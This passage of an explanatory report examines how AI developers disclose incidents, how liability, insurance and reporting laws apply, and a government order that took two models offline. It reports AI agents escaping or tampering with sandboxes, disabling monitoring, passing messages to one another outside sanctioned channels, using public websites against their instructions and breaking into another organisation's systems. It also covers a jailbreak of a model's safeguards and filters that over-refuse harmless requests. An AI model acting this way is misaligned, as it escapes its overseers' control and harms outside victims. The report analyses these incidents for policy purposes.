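- Models in supposedly separate training exercises left one another requests and answers in an internal software store.
- A group of agents shared a workbook through public websites, although their instructions allowed only local files.

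These cases are all far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but they are useful to other developers. A company that lets its models write their own summaries now knows to check those summaries for hidden instructions. The lake case is also hard for outsiders to spot, because the answer was right and the citation led to a real file.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered several of these cases on 25 May, so it took almost four months to publish them. The new deadlines would cut that to a few weeks at most for a simple case, but they do much less for a serious one. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, which has no fixed deadline. OpenAI can issue an early notice in such cases but does not have to.

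Some of this delay is justified, because publishing the Medicare flaw before Services Australia had repaired the portal would have shown hackers where to look. But this only justifies delay in telling the public; the victim needs the information first. A better rule would set a short deadline for telling the victim privately and leave the public account until the victim is safe. Kwon's promise to notify victims at once partly does this, though OpenAI can still change its own rules.

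### Tens of thousands of incidents

OpenAI's six cases were a small selection. Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Her sources listed escapes from sandboxes, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitors. Many of the incidents were not yet public, and the total could still grow.

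The tens of thousands of incidents include failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave, so the total is not a count of attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm in the real world. Companies also run their models so often that even a rare fault produces a large number of incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape or tamper with its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in tests where it couldn't finish the task any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

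Counting only real break-ins gives a far smaller figure. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude had internet access and found only the three break-ins it disclosed in July, or about one in 47,000 runs. Anthropic blamed them mainly on the faulty test setup.

The large number of incidents is still bad news, whatever their average severity, because it delays the response to serious ones. If staff have 20,000 incidents to sort through and ten involve a break-in at another organisation, those ten victims have to wait until somebody reaches their case. The Medicare breach sat in OpenAI's records for nearly two months in this way. You can't tell from a total whether models are getting worse unless the company publishes how many runs it searched and what it counted.

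Other companies' silence does not show that they have fewer incidents. Google did not confirm that its Gemini models had hacked three companies until someone else reported it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported cases months after they happened. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds can look more dangerous than a rival that never searched. This is one reason a company might want a law that requires all companies to report incidents. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support such a law.

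### What the law requires

Existing laws differ widely in what a company must report and how quickly. The EU's code of practice (third row of the table) is voluntary, and developers of general-purpose models can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so raises that risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
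| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents, on a similarly narrow definition | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from that office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
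| US securities rules for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The Securities and Exchange Commission | The filing itself, at once | Set case by case |

None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. Nobody died or was injured, so most of SB 53's triggers did not apply. OpenAI's shares are not listed, and the securities rule mainly concerns attacks on a company's own systems and data. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it probably does not apply when an unreleased model enters a computer in Australia.

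Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like the one on the German wiki. He wants lawmakers to expand those laws because a voluntary framework has limits. SB 53's rule on deception might cover some later cases, such as the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October. But the company would have to report them only if they had also materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and it would be the first to judge whether they had.

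SB 53 has a similar gap for dangers that have not yet caused harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies don't have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger, although the law protects certain employees who report one. Large developers must send the office summaries of their own assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but an unexpected fault may not appear in those summaries.

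The reporting deadlines also start too late to shorten the longer of the two Medicare delays. California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't search its records doesn't have to report the incidents it would have found. It also avoids embarrassment and the cost of a review like OpenAI's. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to monitor for incidents and allow an inspector to check that they do.

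Low penalties weaken these laws further. In the invented example, where reporting costs $10 million, a $1 million fine would not persuade a company that looks only at money to report, even if it were certain to get caught. Other losses would have to make up the difference, as they did for Cruise. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover is much higher for a large company. It would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

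Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has filed a report under SB 53. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and that even the versions the legislature and governor receive may have trade secrets removed. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary won't name companies, so a hospital choosing a supplier will learn little from it. The Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach violated any laws, and whether to introduce its own mandatory reporting.

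Cruise is still the best example of enforcement. Since 2021 the federal road-safety regulator has required companies to report serious crashes that involve automated driving. Cruise had to file a report, so investigators could compare what it wrote with the video and penalise it for what it had left out. A law that specifies exactly when companies must report makes concealment much easier to prove, because nobody has to argue about whether the company should have reported the incident.

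But a trigger can also be too broad. If developers had to file a full report on every failed escape attempt, 20,000 incidents a year would mean about 55 reports a day. Officials, like OpenAI's staff, would have trouble finding the few serious cases among the rest. Lawmakers could require a prompt report whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, and only regular statistics on attempts the company's own barriers stopped.

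### Reporting without punishment

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

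The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such near misses. Many were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names from each report and shares the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

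This system reduces what a company stands to lose by reporting an incident. It is most useful for near misses, because outsiders have almost no chance of discovering them, so the threat of punishment does little to make companies report them. Most of the incidents Mills describes are near misses. A developer that learns how a rival's agent almost escaped can fix the same weakness before its own agent finds it.

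Critics object that such a system can protect careless companies. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks. It reported this through a programme that spares airlines a fine if they admit a violation and stop it at once. But an FAA supervisor let Southwest keep flying the planes for another week or so and still benefit from the programme. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.

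NASA's system guards against some of this abuse. It doesn't protect crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot can't avoid a penalty by reporting if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. A version for AI could exclude any incident that harmed an outside organisation, and withdraw protection from a company that reports a fault but keeps running the system without fixing it. The Medicare breach would then require an ordinary report naming the company, while a failed attempt to leave a sandbox could stay confidential.

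Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of American pilots could have made a given mistake, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a useful technical description might identify the one responsible. The protection for those who report also has to suit companies rather than individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake was usually on board and at risk, which is a strong reason not to repeat it. An AI company can profit from the haste that caused a fault, so it needs a stronger incentive to slow down than a pilot does.

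## Does the threat of lawsuits lead companies to shut systems down?

Once people know which company's AI system harmed them, they can sue. A successful lawsuit shifts losses from the victims to the company. In the invented example, the company would withdraw its system only if it bore more than 70% of the expected harm, and it would withdraw it if courts always made it pay in full. But many victims never sue or can't prove their case, and the law often gives a company a stronger reason to restrict a system than to shut it down.

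### Negligence

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to decide what reasonable care requires. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that the owner should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

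In the invented example, withdrawing the system costs the company $35 million and prevents an expected $50 million of harm, so a company that leaves it running is negligent by Hand's test. If the court also counts the $20 million that users would lose, the total cost of withdrawal is $55 million, which is more than the harm prevented, and the company would not be negligent if it left the system running.

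The company may also have a cheaper option than withdrawal. Suppose a $1 million filter would halve the expected harm, from $50 million to $25 million. The company would clearly be negligent not to install it. But with the filter in place, the remaining expected harm would be less than the $35 million cost of withdrawal, so under Hand's test the company would have no duty to shut the system down.

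Juries rarely make these calculations. They usually decide what a reasonable company would have done, and lawyers for the two sides will disagree about the probability of harm, just as engineers do.

### Is a chatbot a product?

A victim can also sue under product liability law, which concerns the product's condition more than its maker's conduct. If a factory makes a faulty kettle, an American victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the whole design is dangerous, many states require the victim to show that a safer design was feasible. For an AI system, the safer design could be an earlier version that the company still has on its servers. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger.

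Product liability rules cover products but not services, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. According to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the product liability claims against OpenAI would fail if a court agreed. Victims could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

AI companies may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from most claims over what their users post. According to the National Law Review, this defence is unlikely to work because the victims object to how the companies designed their chatbots.

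### What changes after a warning

After an incident, it can become negligent to keep running a system that was reasonable to run before. Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $10 million, so it need not spend $35 million on withdrawing the system. If it then learns from an incident that the chance is 5%, the expected harm rises to $50 million and it should withdraw the system. The incident also makes it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the next accident.

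Continuing to run a system after a warning can also expose a company to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. In California, the victim must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. The victim must also link the conduct to someone senior, such as an officer or director who knew about it or approved it. An engineer's email warning an executive can therefore become important evidence, which gives executives a reason to act on such emails but also a reason to prefer not to receive them.

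The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when the car was hit from behind. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, but the company decided against inexpensive repairs. In February 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager with severe burns. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. Four months after the verdict, Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars. Federal regulators had found a safety defect by then, so the verdict was probably not the only reason.

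### The duty to warn and the duty to recall

Product law developed around goods that leave the maker's possession. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law, covers dangers that a seller discovers after the sale.

Under section 10, the seller must warn customers after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would. The court considers whether the seller knew or should have known of a substantial risk, whether it could identify the people in danger, whether those people could act on a warning, and whether the risk justified the effort of warning them. A company that runs a chatbot can usually warn users easily, by showing each of them a message the next time they log in.

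Section 11 makes the duty to recall much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or regulator specifically required a recall, or if it began one voluntarily and then carried it out carelessly. The Restatement argues that a broader duty would force manufacturers to recall old products whenever they invented a safer one, and that government agencies are better placed than courts to weigh the costs.

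California law goes further and lets a jury find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or repair a dangerous product if a reasonable manufacturer would have done so. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in the state.

The narrow duty to recall also gives less protection to a company that runs its model on its own servers than to a toaster maker, because the company generates each new answer itself. Someone harmed by the system can argue that the company should not have kept offering it after learning it was dangerous, and that claim doesn't depend on a duty to recall. The duties to warn and recall matter more for a company that has published its model's weights, because it can no longer control the copies.

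### Can victims use a repair as evidence?

A company may fear that withdrawing a system will look like an admission of fault. But under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the victim can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule encourages companies to make repairs without waiting for the lawsuit to end. Victims can still use a repair for other purposes, such as proving that it was feasible if the company denies that it was.

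Rule 407 covers only safety changes that a company makes after the injury. If a company adds a filter in March and the filter fails to protect someone in May, the rule doesn't stop that person from telling the court about the filter. Many courts also let victims use a company's internal investigation as evidence, because finding out what went wrong is not itself a repair.

California's state courts follow a different rule, which bars evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence but not as proof of a defect under strict product liability. Most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are in those courts, so the families could try to use OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o as evidence that the model was defective.

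Even so, a company that has just discovered a serious fault is usually safer in court if it shuts the system down. Doing so might help people the system has already harmed prove their cases, but leaving it running could harm more people, who could all point out that the company knew about the fault.

### The new European rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles the argument over whether software is a product or a service. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

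The directive also extends a manufacturer's responsibility beyond the day of sale. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. That defense is no longer available if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. The developer of the pharmacy's assistant could not defend itself by saying that the model gave good advice until the update.

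Victims often can't see how an AI system works, so the directive also makes it easier to prove a case. Once a victim presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to disprove these presumptions.

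| Question | Federal rule or Restatement | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company withdraw a dangerous product? | Only if a law or regulator specifically requires it, though a voluntary recall must be careful | Yes, if a reasonable manufacturer would | No separate duty, though other EU safety laws may require it |
| Can a victim use a later repair or recall to prove a defect? | No | Yes, under strict product liability | The court considers a recall but doesn't presume a defect from it |
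| Who has to prove a defect? | The victim | The victim, though in some design cases the company must justify its design | The victim, with help from presumptions |
| Can a business claim compensation? | Rarely under product liability if its losses are purely financial | The same | No, only individuals can |

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A company such as Hugging Face could not claim under it and would have to rely on other laws. A company whose faulty system causes harm covered by the directive is liable to those who can claim, however careful it was, so it has more reason to repair or withdraw the system early.

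### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become intensely attached to a chatbot on the company's service, Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters. Garcia's claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had close ties to the company.

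In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. Character Technologies argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's output, but the judge would not accept this so early in the case. The National Law Review reports that she treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* calls the question open. The accounts differ partly because the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue. The parties settled before any court decided whether the design was defective.

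Character Technologies announced new protections for minors the week Garcia sued, and later introduced a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025, thirteen months after the lawsuit began, it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots but let adults continue.

This is one of the clearest examples of a company withdrawing part of an AI service after a lawsuit over a death. But it is hard to say how much the Garcia lawsuit influenced the decision. Other families had sued by then, federal officials were asking questions, and senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors. The company mentioned regulators and news reports.

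### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They accuse the company of releasing a defective product, failing to warn parents and putting profit before children's safety, according to Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

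What OpenAI knew is a central issue. The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the conversations continued. Orlins, a public defender who campaigns on the issue, summarises these allegations in the newsletter *Objection*. A software flag doesn't prove that any employee knew about Adam, but OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger if its own system was detecting it.

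OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It blames what it calls misuse, noting that its terms forbid users from seeking advice on self-harm, and says he had suicidal thoughts for years before using the product. Orlins adds that OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The misuse argument is weak because manufacturers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse. The dispute over causation is more serious, although a person's earlier illness doesn't excuse a company whose product made it worse.

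OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by introducing parental controls. Thubron reports that it also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it relaxed some of its restrictions on conversations about mental health a month later. But it kept GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, in service for almost six months after his parents sued.

Other families also sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that Raine was among five wrongful death cases in the original request to coordinate the lawsuits. By December 2026, one San Francisco judge had 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the main questions was still whether ChatGPT is a product.

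The parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib brought one of the newer cases. He died in April 2026, months after OpenAI had changed its rules for minors. His family alleges that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that it alerted nobody. If the allegation is right, OpenAI's changes left a dangerous gap. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the family wants children's access restricted until ChatGPT's safety has been independently verified.

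One lawsuit closely resembles the case of the faulty pharmacy assistant. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents of Bowen Wan allege that GPT-4o wrote a plan for her to come off her seizure medicine over about 25 days. She reportedly died on 12 February 2026, and OpenAI removed the model from its consumer app the next day. The company pointed out that it had since discontinued the model, but that doesn't answer a claim about what happened while the model was in service.

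Wan's parents argue that OpenAI's own rulebook shows the company knew how to build a stronger safeguard. The rulebook makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm limit that users can't override, but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice. A firm ban on medical advice might have protected Wan, but it could also stop ChatGPT from answering a harmless question about whether to take a tablet with food. IBTimes UK reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

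People harmed by a system can sue, but people who lose a helpful answer like this because a company restricted its system hardly ever can. A company that thinks only about lawsuits may therefore restrict a useful system too much, even though it would lose some customers by doing so.

### Lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. It wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. It asks for no damages, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

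LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law. It alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the Hugging Face break-in knowingly or through "willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST bases this claim partly on OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards and give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control.

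AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, prevents OpenAI from defending itself by arguing that the agents acted on their own. The company can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it. LASST must also show that it has a right to sue, since it was not the victim. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed a second lawsuit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models, misled the public about those safeguards, and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California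 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The case shows how a second incident can hurt a company in court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Bonta cites the agent that got online on 20 September, after OpenAI said it had strengthened its security. In July, OpenAI could argue that such an attack was unprecedented.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day to search its records for incidents. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack, the total would be $3.5 million. It could be much larger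 if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled.

The other remedies matter more. Bonta also wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI doesn't sell its internal tests. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, and Florida had asked a court to temporarily halt the development of OpenAI's technology.

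OpenAI decided on its July and August pauses before either LASST or Bonta sued over the attack, so neither lawsuit can explain them. Fear of future lawsuits may have played a part, but OpenAI cited security and safety.

### Insurance

Liability insurance pays some of a company's legal costs and damages, so it can weaken the pressure that lawsuits create. But an insurer can also require precautions before it offers cover, such as sprinklers in a factory. If an insurer asked to see a tested shutdown procedure, an AI developer would have a reason to prepare one.

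Some insurers have avoided the risk instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the cost, and a fault in one popular model could harm thousands of policyholders at once.

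Suppose the company in the invented example would have to pay for all $1 billion of harm. If its insurer covered $800 million, a 5% chance of losing the other $200 million would be an expected loss of $10 million, and the company would keep the system running. Without insurance, its expected loss would be $50 million and it would withdraw the system. Insurance exclusions therefore make a rich company more careful, but a small company may go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing.

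A company also can't rely on insurance after a serious warning. Policies generally don't cover harm the policyholder knew about when it bought them, and California doesn't allow insurers to pay punitive damages. Managers who keep a dangerous system running may therefore be risking the company's own money.

### Are existing laws enough?

Ingham (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks AI needs no new laws because market forces can manage its risks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* quotes an interview in which he warned that developers that can't contain their experiments face enormous civil and possibly criminal liability, and said they should shut down. He added that a chief executive who thinks a product is unsafe can decide not to launch it.

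Nvidia sells chips to these companies, so it would lose sales if new laws slowed them down. But his argument has some merit. *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*, a blog post prompted by another of his interviews, compares AI developers to carmakers. A carmaker that expects costly claims has a reason to test its cars and repair defects before anyone sues. Liability also applies to new dangers that no regulator has thought of, and it lets the company choose the cheapest way to prevent them.

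The events at OpenAI are evidence against his view. In 2026, the company's executives went ahead with unmonitored tests despite employees' warnings, even though negligence law, hacking laws and AB 316 all applied. A large verdict might make future executives more careful. But Garcia, the case that has come closest to one so far, ended in a settlement, so companies still don't know how much a court would make them pay.

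Victims may also struggle to prove what caused the harm. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused such a crime because a person chose to commit it. The link is much easier to prove when an agent breaks into a computer by itself, if somebody kept the records and traced the agent to its developer.

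Suppose victims in the invented example would win full compensation in only 40% of cases. The company's expected payment would be $20 million, less than the $35 million cost of stopping. If courts doubled the awards with punitive damages, the expected payment would rise to $40 million and the company would stop. Punitive damages can make up for cases that victims fail to bring or prove, although American courts limit how large they can be.

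Lawsuits can't fully deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it. A company that owns only $500 million can't lose more than that, even if it causes $1 billion of harm. If the chance of disaster is 5%, its expected loss is $25 million, so it will keep running the system if shutting it down would cost more than that, even if it is certain to lose in court. The same applies to much richer companies when the possible harm exceeds what they own, as it could in the disasters that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers.

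The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, and he would require developers to carry insurance. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had money. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk.

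### Lawsuits and silence

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for faults, because an investigation creates evidence that the company knew about a danger and makes it harder to claim ignorance. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found a similar problem in computer security when they interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). Lawyers often took charge of the response to a break-in so that they could keep the findings confidential. Some told investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, which made it harder for the company to prevent another attack.

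The lawsuits against OpenAI could also lead its rivals to disclose less, since a company that publishes nothing gives others less to quote against it. LASST quotes OpenAI's own account of the July test, and the Associated Press reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring.

But staying silent also brought OpenAI legal trouble. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation, and IBTimes UK reports that it had made public only 27 of the more than 80 incidents when he sued. An American company must also preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, and a court can punish it for destroying them, but it usually has no general duty to create them.

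Shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious dangers, which gives companies a reason to investigate. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people, shareholders accused the directors of failing to monitor safety. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a way for warnings of serious dangers to reach them. Shareholders rarely win these cases, because they have to prove bad faith and not just poor judgement.

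Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stay silent by extending the idea behind Rule 407 to safety investigations that companies carry out promptly. Victims could still claim full compensation and use the original logs as evidence, but they could not use the company's later analysis of its mistakes. A company that found a danger and left the system running should lose this protection, because otherwise it could use an investigation to hide what it knew.

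## Who outside the company can force a shutdown?

A government order can take an AI system offline within hours, while lawsuits often last years. The United States first forced a frontier model offline this way in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work.

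Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). The law firm Steptoe cites an Axios report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers that day but kept its older models in service.

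The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon".

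Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In the demonstration it reviewed, Fable 5 had found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic doubts that any developer can build a jailbreak-proof model. It argued that if governments withdrew models over findings like this one, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the leading companies.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one working attack. If so, the order took almost nothing away from attackers, who could use models that were still on sale.

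Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a valuable product at stake, but the government has done little to support its own account. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. When asked who had carried out the evaluation, he pointed to the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. Anthropic says researchers from that centre agree that both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 are extraordinarily strong.

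In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that Anthropic contradicts itself by calling its model uniquely dangerous and then saying that a jailbreak of it reveals nothing special. But both claims can be true, because a model may be dangerous without its safeguards while a particular jailbreak gets past only some of them. Anthropic says it had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's jailbreak got only such requests through.

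### How the models came back

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Some users complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for official tests. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online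 after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

The dispute therefore ended with a restriction, which would have been a better response from the start. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness, the government had some reason to compel the company to act, but it could have tried to require a filter. A ban on foreign nationals would not have fixed the weakness, because any American could still have used the jailbreak.

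### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so probably few customers depended on it. Those whose software switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model were more likely to be affected. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their sales, programming and customer-service tools for hidden connections to the two models. They could switch to Opus 4.8, but some first had to check whether their contracts and industry rules allowed it.

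In an open letter quoted by Steptoe, security specialists led by Alex Stamos complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". By Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, the order hurt defenders more than it hurt attackers.

Customers outside the United States also worried about political and legal disputes in Washington, which Mishcon de Reya points out can now deprive a British firm of a model within hours. Most contracts let an AI supplier suspend its service to comply with the law, so the firm might get no compensation. The research company Gartner advised customers to build systems that don't depend on a single model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend the same fallback, which customers could use whether a government or a developer cut off the model.

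### Did the government have the power?

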